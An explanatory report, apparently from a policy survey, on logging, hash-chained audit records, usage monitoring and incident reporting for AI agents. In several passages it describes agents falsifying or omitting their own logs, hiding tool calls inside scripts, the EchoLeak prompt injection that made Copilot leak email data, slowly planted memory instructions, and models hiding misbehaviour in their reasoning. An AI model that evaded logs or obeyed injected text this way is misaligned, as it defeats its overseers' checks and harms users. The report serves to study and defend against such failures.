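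4. If the shopping agent gives one of its copies permission to ask for quotes, its software stores a "delegation record" that states who received the permission, what it allows and when it expires.
5. Suppose the only dishwasher in stock costs £415 and the user agrees to raise the limit. An "authorization transition record" stores the old limit, the new one and the approval that caused the change.
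6. The bank stores its own action record of the payment, again under the same trace ID.

Months later, an auditor can ask each company for the records with that trace ID and put them in order using their references to preceding records. Each company keeps its own records, so no central system has to monitor the purchase as it happens. The retailer and the bank record the requests they receive, even if the agent reports sending something different.

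With linked records, the auditor in the installation dispute could read the user's instruction, the shopping agent's enquiry and the retailer's reply in order, and find the step where installation was left out. Kühlewind and Birkholz give a similar example, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all take part, and without linked records the user cannot tell which of them to ask for a refund.

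The chain breaks if any company along the way drops the context. It can also mislead. A trace ID is only a number, so a dishonest agent that learned it could attach it to an unrelated request, which would then appear to be part of the dishwasher purchase. One option in the draft is to place the audit context inside the access token, which would make this deception harder if the issuer signs the token.

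Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a company receiving the context can also learn who took part earlier and roughly how large and complicated the whole task is. The retailer might work out that it is the fifth seller the agent has asked, or recognise a customer who has bought from it before. To limit this, they suggest that the sender could encrypt the trace ID so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or use a different ID with each company. In the first version of the draft, from May 2026, they also describe replacing the delegation chain at a company's boundary with a code that only the originating company can translate. But if each company received a different ID, the bank and the retailer could no longer match their records without the shopping company's help, which is a problem if the shopping company is under investigation.

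Both proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The IETF has endorsed neither. Birkholz and colleagues published their first version in February 2026 and revised it on 31 August. Slides for an IETF meeting presented it as a response to the lack of any IETF standard for agents' conversation records. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft on 7 September. They intend it as an informational document, which would not be a standard even if the IETF published it, and they describe the field names in their examples as placeholders. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* sets out a request for an IETF session on forming a working group. Web Bot Auth took more than ten months to get from an approved charter to a first official draft, so a finished standard for joining agents' records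 is probably years away.

### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

An auditor who has all the records still needs to know whether anyone changed them. The shopping company, for example, might prefer a log that omits the retailer's statement that installation costs extra.

A tamper-evident log makes changes to its records detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result.

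Call the hash function H, number the records from 1 to n, and choose a fixed starting value h₀. The logging software computes a hash for each record in turn:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The software computes each hash from the current record and the previous hash, so each hash depends on every record up to that point. In the dishwasher log, h₈ depends on all eight records. If the company later edits record 6, h₆ changes, and so do h₇ and h₈.

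The chain is not enough by itself, because the company can edit record 6, recompute the last three hashes in a fraction of a second, and present a consistent log. To detect the edit, an auditor recomputes the chain from the records and compares the result with the original h₈, which an outside party must already hold.

To pass this check with an altered log, the company would need a different sequence of eight records that leads to the same h₈. If record 8 or h₇ differs between the two versions, then two different inputs to H have given the same result, which nobody knows how to produce. If both are identical, the same argument applies to record 7 and h₆, and so on back through the log. Because at least one record differs, working backwards must reach a step where two different inputs gave the same hash. Altering the log without detection is therefore at least as hard as finding two such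 inputs.

The outside party needs to store only a 32-byte hash and the number of records, and it never sees the user's email. The company can still rewrite any record made since it last sent a hash, because nobody else holds a hash that covers that record. If it sends one every hour, it can rewrite up to an hour of records, which can cover many of an agent's actions.

A deployer may also have to delete personal data while keeping the chain intact. If each record contains a hash of the message and the message itself is stored separately, the deployer can delete the message without changing the chain. But someone with the hash could still work out a short message such as "£385" by hashing every possible price until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a random value to the message before hashing it, and delete that value together with the message.

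Kühlewind and Birkholz give the outside role to a "transparency log", a service that issues a receipt for each new entry and never removes old ones. Its operator should show every auditor the same history. Otherwise the shopping company could register an accurate log for the regulator and a flattering one for its customers. Because the operator might be dishonest, they suggest that deployers with stronger requirements register their records with several services and check that the histories agree. The arrival of even a bare hash reveals that an interaction took place and when.

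Companies and individuals have submitted related designs. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that contains a log with a SHA-256 hash chain, a digital signature and a small program for checking both. The file would reveal whether a recipient had changed the log, but would not by itself reveal a change by the company that holds the signing key, since that company could rebuild the chain and sign it again.

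### False records and missing ones

A hash chain protects the records the software writes, even if they are inaccurate or incomplete. If the agent pays £410 and the software records £385, the chain preserves the wrong amount and every check succeeds. If the software never records the payment, the hashes still follow one another without a gap, and an auditor has no reason to suspect that a record is missing.

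Birkholz and colleagues state that a valid signature also does not make a record's contents true, and that it cannot reveal changes someone made before signing. A signer can also backdate entries. A receipt from an outside service proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record might still describe events that never happened.

An activity log could be inaccurate or incomplete through mistakes as easily as through fraud. Logging software usually records an agent's use of the tools its developer has connected to it. If one of those tools runs programs, the agent can write a short script that contacts twenty websites, and the log may show only one successful tool call. An agent that controls its own recording can also omit or falsify entries, or even a whole transcript.

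One remedy is to have a separate system keep the log. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, proposes that the platform that created the agent sign the log entries, and claims that the agent therefore cannot forge, alter or omit its own records. This is fairly convincing for the events Hood's log covers, which are an agent's creation, changes in its status and the withdrawal of its identity, because the platform carries out those actions itself. It would be much less convincing for tool calls, which a platform can record only if they pass through it. A recorder that belongs to the deployer offers protection against a misbehaving agent, but very little against a deployer that wants to hide something.

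Attestation, a method for proving which program a computer is running, could show that a record came from unmodified logging software. Kühlewind and Birkholz include it as an option. Attestation would make the £385 entry harder to fake, but it wouldn't help with the script, because the logging software would be working as designed.

The best way to detect a missing record is probably to compare the log with one kept by someone else. If the bank's log contains a payment under the purchase's trace ID and the deployer's log does not, the auditor knows that something is wrong. Joining records and protecting them are therefore more useful together than either would be alone. This check doesn't work for events that involve no outside company, such as the memory write in span 05, which only the deployer could have recorded. The same is true of the model's reasoning, unless a separate developer runs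 the model and keeps the requests. Kühlewind and Birkholz also concede that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what it received, or if all the operators involved collude.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act is the main general law on AI logs, but its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and certain AI components of regulated products. An agent that buys dishwashers would not normally count as high-risk.

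Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must be enough to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article lists required fields only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for other high-risk systems, including agents, and doesn't mention tool calls, delegation to another agent or a shared trace ID.

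Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If a bank uses a vendor's credit-scoring agent on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold nearly all the logs and the bank very few. These articles don't require an outside service that the agent consults to keep a matching record.

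Six months is shorter than some other rules require. Birkholz and colleagues list 12 months for the payment-card industry's security standard, with the most recent three immediately accessible, and 30 months for US federal systems, of which 18 can be in slower storage. They recommend at least 12 months for agents' conversation records. They also compare rules on protecting logs from alteration, quoting the payment-card standard and several others, but have no entry for the AI Act. A plain text file that an administrator could edit might therefore satisfy the Act's Articles 12 and 19, though other duties, such as those on cybersecurity, could require more.

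The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

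Technical standards could supply the missing fields before then. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems, but Birkholz and colleagues still cited it as a draft at the end of August 2026. A deployer building a log now therefore has to plan for the legal minimum of six months' retention and choose for itself what each record should contain.

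## What could be disclosed about agent use while it is happening?

Activity logs are mostly useful afterwards, when someone wants to know why a task went wrong. While agents are still running, a deployer can monitor them in real time, but outsiders depend on usage disclosure, which even a company that monitors its agents thoroughly may not provide.

### Monitoring inside the deployer

In the dishwasher purchase, the deployer's software could check each step before it takes effect. If the agent tried to pay £415, the software would block the payment for exceeding the £400 limit. It could also stop the agent from sending the user's card number to the retailer in a message, or from starting a sixth copy of itself when the deployer allows five.

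Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as bans on certain activities, limits on tools and caps on usage. Software can also flag unusual behaviour that doesn't break a rule. The checks have to be automatic because agents act too quickly for people to review each step, but a user whose agent has been stopped could ask a person to review the decision.

They also suggest flagging agents that gain a lot of influence, for example by making very large transactions, running many sub-agents or connecting to many physical systems at once. None of this is necessarily harmful, but a mistake by such an agent would do more damage. The deployer could pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

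A monitor can check a payment without keeping a record of it, which is how some cloud companies that promise not to log customers' data can still check it for abuse in real time. A few checks need some stored data, such as the running total used to enforce a daily spending limit, but that total is one number per user and reveals much less than a log.

A monitor that discards the data it checks catches only what someone has already told it to look for. The misunderstanding about "delivery" would have passed every check described above. If the deployer later learned that such misunderstandings were common, it would have no records to search for earlier cases. It also couldn't review how often the monitor had blocked something harmless. Chan and colleagues expect logs to help, since analysts can find new kinds of bad behaviour in them and then add checks for those.

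### Indicators that need several companies' data

Some behaviour is a problem only when many agents do it. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents moving money or data between the same places, which could crash a server or a market if a very large number of them did it. They propose a monitoring system that uses agent identifiers to track which agents interact, and raises a flag when a measure of their collective activity passes a threshold.

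Suppose a false rumour about a savings bank appears on a popular website, and 40 deployers each run agents for 500 of the bank's customers. Within an hour, all the agents withdraw their users' savings. Each deployer sees 500 withdrawals, which might be normal for a busy hour. The bank sees 20,000, but unless the requests carry identifiers, it may not know that agents made them or that the agents might all be reacting to the same web page. If the customers' savings were spread over 30 banks, no bank would see the total either.

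Financial regulators already deal with a similar problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that correlated price movements could indicate collusion between pricing algorithms. This indicator looks easier to compute because many prices are public. The table shows invented weekly price changes for one dishwasher model at two retailers whose agents set their prices, along with changes in the wholesale price both retailers pay.

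| Week | Retailer A | Retailer B | Wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +£5 | +£4 | +£4 |
| 2 | −£3 | −£2 | −£2 |
| 3 | +£4 | +£5 | +£4 |
| 4 | −£2 | −£3 | −£2 |

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two series move together, from −1 for exactly opposite movements to 1 for movements exactly in step. The two retailers have a correlation of 0.96, which looks suspicious. But subtracting the wholesale changes leaves +1, −1, 0 and 0 for retailer A, and 0, 0, +1 and −1 for retailer B. Those remainders have a correlation of zero, so the retailers appear simply to have passed on their costs.

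A real investigation would need far more than four weeks of data, but public prices would not be enough over any period. An investigator also needs the retailers' costs, which are usually private, and would want to know whether the same model sets both prices. A deployer could compute the indicator on its own only if it served both retailers, in which case it would be investigating its own product.

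Thresholds are also hard to set, because nobody can decide that 20,000 withdrawals an hour is abnormal without knowing how many agents make withdrawals in an ordinary hour. Even this kind of monitoring therefore depends on someone disclosing routine figures.

### Three kinds of data, and the value of linking them

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments collect routine figures of this sort. Their proposal covers language-model systems in general, of which agents are one type, and divides the data into three kinds:

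- Model integration and usage: which products companies have built on a model, and which industries use them. This usually comes from the model's host, the company that runs the model and sells access to it.
- Application usage: what people do with a particular product. This usually comes from the company that makes the product.
- Impacts and incidents: what happened as a result, according to incident reports, surveys of affected people or economic statistics.

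The proposal's main point is that these data are more useful together. Suppose a regulator receives 30 complaints in a month about shopping agents that bought the wrong thing. The complaint rate is 0.003% if agents made a million purchases that month, but 0.3% if they made 10,000, and the regulator needs application usage data to know which. If complaints rise in the same week at three shopping companies, integration data might show that all three use the same model, in which case the regulator should probably start with the model's developer.

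Stein and colleagues use the example of software that screens job applications. Usage data could show that many employers rely on the same few systems, so a biased system would repeatedly reject the same people. They also cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which links data on a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and can then add a warning to the drug or withdraw it.

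They describe their list of data points that governments could request as preliminary. The table gives a selection, with the use and the drawback they see in each.

| Kind | Data point | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Number of users and total volume of model use | Shows how common AI is and how fast its use is growing | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Integration | Use by industry | Shows whether a critical industry depends too much on a few systems | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
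| Integration | Minutes per month when a model is unavailable | Helps limit the harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already discourages outages |
| Application | Purpose of a request, such as screening CVs | Tells regulators which uses to examine first | Commercially sensitive |
| Application | Degree of tool use, such as web access | Indicates how far systems could act on their own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
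| Application | Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Supports research on over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may be untypical |
| Impacts and incidents | Refused requests and closed accounts | Measures misuse and how well safeguards work | May encourage companies to detect less misuse; informs attackers |

The drawback in the last row seems the most serious. A company that closes 10,000 accounts for misuse looks worse than one that closes 100, even if the only difference is that it searched harder.

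User numbers also depend on the definition of a user. Young (2026) reports in *Adoption Telemetry* that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts as a user anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in a supported application in the past 28 days. Young, a consultant, objects that such a count treats someone who tries the assistant twice a week the same as someone whose whole job it has changed.

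Only the row on tool use was designed for agents, and the others would undercount what agents do. In the log of the dishwasher purchase, one instruction led to three calls to the model, three tool calls and an enquiry to another agent. A total for model use would include the three model calls, and a count by purpose would include one shopping request, but neither would show that the agent had spent £385 of someone's money. To follow agents, a government would need counts of their actions, such as payments, messages sent and tasks passed to other agents.

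Some use would be missing from the figures entirely. A company that rents servers to run a downloadable model still has a host that could report its use. But people who run such models on their own machines are their own hosts, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting data from large numbers of them would be difficult.

### Counting agents' tools from public data

Researchers can measure some things about agent use without any company's cooperation, because many of the tools that agents use are public software with public download counts. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, who also led the 2024 proposal, used both the tools and their download counts in *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

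The study covers Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. A calendar server, for instance, might have one tool for reading appointments and another for adding them.

Stein found 73,338 candidate MCP servers on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of such servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that a language model judged not to be real servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

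The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. People with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted a sample independently, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time. The match was 72% on whether a server was "general-purpose", meaning it gave an agent access to an open environment such as the web.

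Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, from npm and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. The main results are:

- Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads.
- Action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.
- General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.
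- The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Download counters record installations rather than use, so a payment tool that a programmer installs, tries once and forgets counts the same as one that a company installs and its agents use a million times. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine for every test may download the same server each time. The counters also miss copies stored on a company's own systems, servers that run remotely, and ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot. Stein warns that the figures might mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

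The figures for action tools rest on a further assumption. The registries count downloads of whole servers, so Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has seven tools that click and type and three that read pages, each installation adds seven uses of action tools and three of perception tools, even if the agent only reads pages. Part of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from a few popular servers that have many action tools. Downloads are concentrated enough for this to matter, since 13 servers accounted for 79% of those from npm. The direction of the trend is believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

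The geographical results are weaker still. They cover 528 servers with action tools and only include PyPI downloads up to October 2025. PyPI's users are mostly Western. Stein puts the US share of downloads at about half in most of the paper but at 57% in the conclusion. Internet addresses also show the location of the machine rather than the programmer, and many programmers rent machines in other countries.

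The method's main advantage is speed. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator that noticed sudden growth in payment tools could ask banks about it before payments by agents became common. The monitoring was part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England that covered payments among other subjects.

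Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries as general-purpose tools spread. If an agent buys a dishwasher by controlling a browser, the count records a download of a browser tool, which looks the same whether the agent is shopping or testing a website. Agents may also start to write their own tools as needed, which would leave nothing public to count. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, although developers still published those servers.

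### What AI companies' own data show

Companies that run agents or sell access to models can count actual use. Stein compares several studies based on such data, three of which cover products that let AI systems act. One used data from Anthropic's API, through which customers' software calls Anthropic's models. Another used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and the third used data from Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity.

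| Data | Period | What it counts | Share for computing and mathematics | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | November 2025 | API use | 52% | Other developers' customers |
| OpenRouter | May to November 2025 | Tokens | 58% | Companies that buy directly from a model's developer |
| Comet | July to October 2025 | Queries | 30% | Users of every other agent |
| Public MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Downloads | 92% | Users of private, remote and built-in tools |

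Computing is a major use in all four, but the percentages are hard to compare. Suppose an agent handles one programming request that takes 100,000 tokens and nine shopping requests that take 5,000 each. Programming is then 10% of the requests but 69% of the tokens. OpenRouter's 58% and Comet's 30% could therefore describe fairly similar users or very different ones.

The choice of categories matters too. The Anthropic figures use the US government's classification of occupations, and the Comet figures originally used groups of careers from a related government database. The OpenRouter figures came from a Google text classifier, whose categories Stein matched to the occupations. This required some judgement. For example, Stein put role-play, which made up 17% of OpenRouter's tokens, under arts, design and entertainment.

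Categories for human jobs also fit some agents badly. When an agent helps someone buy a dishwasher for their home, the task doesn't belong to any occupation, so a classifier has to pick the nearest one, perhaps purchasing clerk. That label would not show whether the agent paid or only made a list, or whether it dealt with a person or another agent.

The company data in this comparison end in November 2025 at the latest, so they were at least three months old when Stein collected the download figures on 1 March 2026. Data that old are fine for studying employment but too old to detect a bank run in progress. They may even be too old to give a reliable picture of ordinary use, since monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026.

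Anthropic's later studies of tool calls and Claude Code sessions describe what agents do in much more detail, but the company chose what to measure and could cover only its own products. Stein also notes that most research of this kind covers US platforms. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available in China, so data from them can show little about agents there.

Measurements of web traffic could also show agent use from the side of the websites that agents visit. Stein cites a study by Yang and colleagues that lists the sites the agent Comet visited most often, including google.com. The list shows broadly where one company's agent went in the second half of 2025, but not what it was able to do on those sites.

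A large website or network company could count visits from many companies' agents if it could recognise them. Most requests are unsigned, so it might count an agent that controls an ordinary browser as a person. A rise in measured agent traffic could mean that there are more agents, or only that more of them identify themselves. Anyone who publishes such a figure would need to explain how they recognised agents.

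### Meta's reporting arrangement for Muse

In November 2026, Meta agreed to report to a British regulator on Muse, an agent that the public was already using. Muse can send emails, fill in forms, book travel and help with shopping, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Meta launched it in the UK on 24 November, with partners including Sainsbury's, easyJet and Trainline. Muse had gained more than ten million users since its North American launch in September, according to *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* on the Swedish news site Realtid.

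Paul Arnold, chief executive of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme". The scheme is meant to let the ICO scrutinise the technology, users' experience of it and their feedback as the product develops.

The statement gives no further terms, such as which data Meta will provide, how often or for how long, whether the ICO will publish any of it, or what happens if Meta withdraws. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), a legal article published five days after the launch, adds nothing on these points, so the scheme might be a detailed weekly data feed or an occasional meeting.

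Users' feedback would presumably include some complaints, which are evidence of impacts, one of Stein and colleagues' three kinds of data. The announcement does not promise a count of purchases or other actions to compare the complaints with. The ICO's remit is personal data, so it might have little reason to ask how much money Muse spends.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, proposed testing Muse jointly with Meta before the launch to see how the agent behaves with ordinary consumers and what risks arise when it makes purchases. Meta declined, according to Realtid, which cites a report by the magazine *Wired*. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said that such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta described its discussions with regulators as constructive.

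Stein and colleagues foresaw this weakness in voluntary reporting. Voluntary reporting can be set up quickly and flexibly, but it relies on goodwill, and the companies that provide the most information may not be typical. In this case, one company accepted an arrangement with one regulator and turned down a request from another.

Such an arrangement would also have to keep up with changes to the product. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but wants to assess separately whether it may request refunds. A monthly count of "tasks completed" would not show that the agent had begun requesting refunds. The article advises companies that connect their services to an agent to settle in the contract which records each side can see, including records of the user's instructions and the agent's actions. Such a contract could give a retailer some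 of the information it would not otherwise receive, whatever Meta reports to the ICO.

Even very good reports from Meta would cover only one company's agent. The ICO has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections. If the ICO received regular figures from several companies, in the same categories and for the same hours, it could begin to look for patterns across their agents that no deployer can see alone. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post by an ICO executive director, promises guidance on agents in spring 2027 but does not mention a common reporting format.

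## What do incident reports add, and what do they miss?

An incident report describes a single event in enough detail that someone might work out the cause. If Meta told the ICO that Muse had made a million purchases in a month, the ICO could not tell from that figure why one of them went wrong.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines one as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. Wei and Heim also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The choice of definition matters a lot in practice, because several of the best-known incidents of 2026 caused little measurable harm.

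### Finding out why an agent failed

Aviation investigators use a standard list of causes that runs from a pilot's slip up to the airline's management. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose something similar for agents, with three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem.
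- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task. The user's instruction might be vague, a tool might be unavailable or have more access than the task needs, or a web page might contain hostile text.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent handles the task. They can occur when it observes information, interprets it, chooses what to do, or carries out the choice.

Any of the four types of cognitive error could leave the dishwasher uninstalled. The agent might overlook the line in the retailer's reply that says installation costs extra. It might process the line but take "delivery" to include installation. It might interpret everything correctly and still choose the cheaper order, or it might choose installation and then fill in the order form incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for faults visible in an agent's outputs or behaviour and do not assume that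 agents think like people.

A single incident can have causes of all three kinds. The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could read users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The table lists some possible causes and the evidence that would help test each one.

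| Possible cause | Kind | Evidence needed | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding failed to filter out the hidden instruction | System | The filter's own log and documentation | A better input filter |
| The scaffolding allowed confidential data to leave | System | Logs of the checks on outputs | Stricter limits on where data can go |
| Copilot could reach hostile email and private data in the same task | Contextual | The tools available and their permissions | Narrower access |
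| The model treated the hidden text as the user's request | Cognitive (understanding) | The full prompt and the model's reasoning | Clearer marking of text from outsiders |
| The model identified the text as an outsider's but obeyed it | Cognitive (decision) | The model's reasoning | Training on whose instructions take priority |

An investigator might begin with the filter's log. If the filter never checked the email, the scaffolding is at least part of the explanation. If the filter checked the email and passed it, the investigator would next read the exact text that reached the model and any reasoning the model produced before it revealed the data. The investigator could then rerun the event with one change, such as a new filter, to see whether the leak still occurs.

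The rerun needs the same model version and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. Microsoft presumably has this information, but the public advisories on EchoLeak do not include it, so outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most or whether the fix was adequate.

The model's reasoning is useful evidence, but it can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI researchers showing that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating could lead models to hide their misbehaviour. A developer that trains its model's reasoning to look harmless might therefore damage evidence it would need after an incident.

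The paper distinguishes what a company should put in a report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the system, the settings that aren't sensitive, and a description of the tools. The company would keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and details of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent used it.

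Many companies don't keep logs for long. When Ezell and colleagues published their paper in 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The paper recommends longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases from a user's account.

The public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, contain even less detail because they rely largely on news articles, which rarely include an agent's logs. They can show that a certain kind of harm is getting more coverage, but usually not whether two incidents had the same cause. For example, two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car might look alike in a database even if one car failed to detect that the vehicle ahead was braking and the other misread a stop sign.

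### Extra evidence when someone attacks an agent

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report should contain when someone has compromised an agent. The paper argues that the framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan focuses on non-security incidents, and that security reports need more information about how an attacker got in.

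The most important addition is probably a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. With it, an investigator could trace an instruction the shopping agent obeyed back to the receipt email in which it was planted weeks earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might plant instructions so gradually that the six months of logs the EU AI Act requires would expire before anyone noticed.

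They also want reports to compare the agent's design with what happened, including how much autonomy the agent had. A deployer might design the shopping agent to ask before every payment, but if the user clicked "always allow", nobody reviewed the payment that went wrong. A report should also list both the tools the agent could have used and those it did use. These lists may differ, just as researchers have found that Android apps often request more permissions than they use.

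When one agent delegates work to another, the report should show who started the task and whose permissions each tool call used. Suppose one of the shopping agent's five copies makes an unauthorised payment. It might have used the user's account, or an agent account with different limits. The original instruction might have been harmless, and the copy might have picked up a malicious one from a web page.

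The messages between agents matter because malicious instructions can spread through ordinary conversation. Some failures also come from the interaction between agents, as in the dispute over installation, where a report on either agent alone would show no fault.

The full list has 17 items, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which should be mandatory. They also don't know how much activity before and after an incident a company needs to log. The list includes the authentication tokens the agent used. A report containing a working token could let a reader access the same services as the agent, so a company would have to cancel the token or replace it with a reference before filing.

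### How reports can leak secrets or mislead

Pustozerova and colleagues describe several ways to abuse a reporting system. An attacker who knows which events trigger a report could design an attack that avoids them. A compromised agent might alter its logs. If a company uses an agent to write or analyse its reports, the attacker could try to manipulate that agent.

A duty to report incidents could motivate someone to attack a rival's system, because the rival would then have to disclose confidential details of how it works.

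Publishing only totals reduces the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents of a certain type only when it has received at least ten reports. An attacker could pose as nine companies and file a false report from each, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the regulator then publishes a total of ten, the attacker learns that exactly one other company has had such an incident, and may be able to guess which.

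To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each covers many incidents. A category such as "prompt injection through email" would help a regulator count cases like EchoLeak, but would not show whether the filter or the model was at fault. They therefore propose different levels of detail for public release, reproducing an incident, and court cases. This seems right, although someone would still need to store the most detailed version securely.

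### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Most existing laws require much less than either group of researchers recommends. The table compares the main rules with the federal measures that followed in October 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" that cause specified harms | National authorities; in some cases the EU's AI Office | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
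| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
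| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| White House task force's demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Affected parties and the government | Immediately |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents (voluntary) | "Control incidents" and near misses | NIST and the NSA | No fixed deadline in the published summaries |

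Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, even though the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The article covers only incidents that cause a harm listed in the Act, so a flaw like EchoLeak would not count unless someone used it to cause such a harm.

The rules for general-purpose models use the same definition of a serious incident, which the EU wrote for complete AI systems before it added models to the Act. The definition includes serious harm to property, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, a hack that damages no equipment would not be reportable.

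Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count, and the voluntary Code of Practice for developers contains a similar rule. Neither binds the courts. LawAI considers the Commission's reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform regulators of new risks, and the Commission is the only body that enforces the rules for these models.

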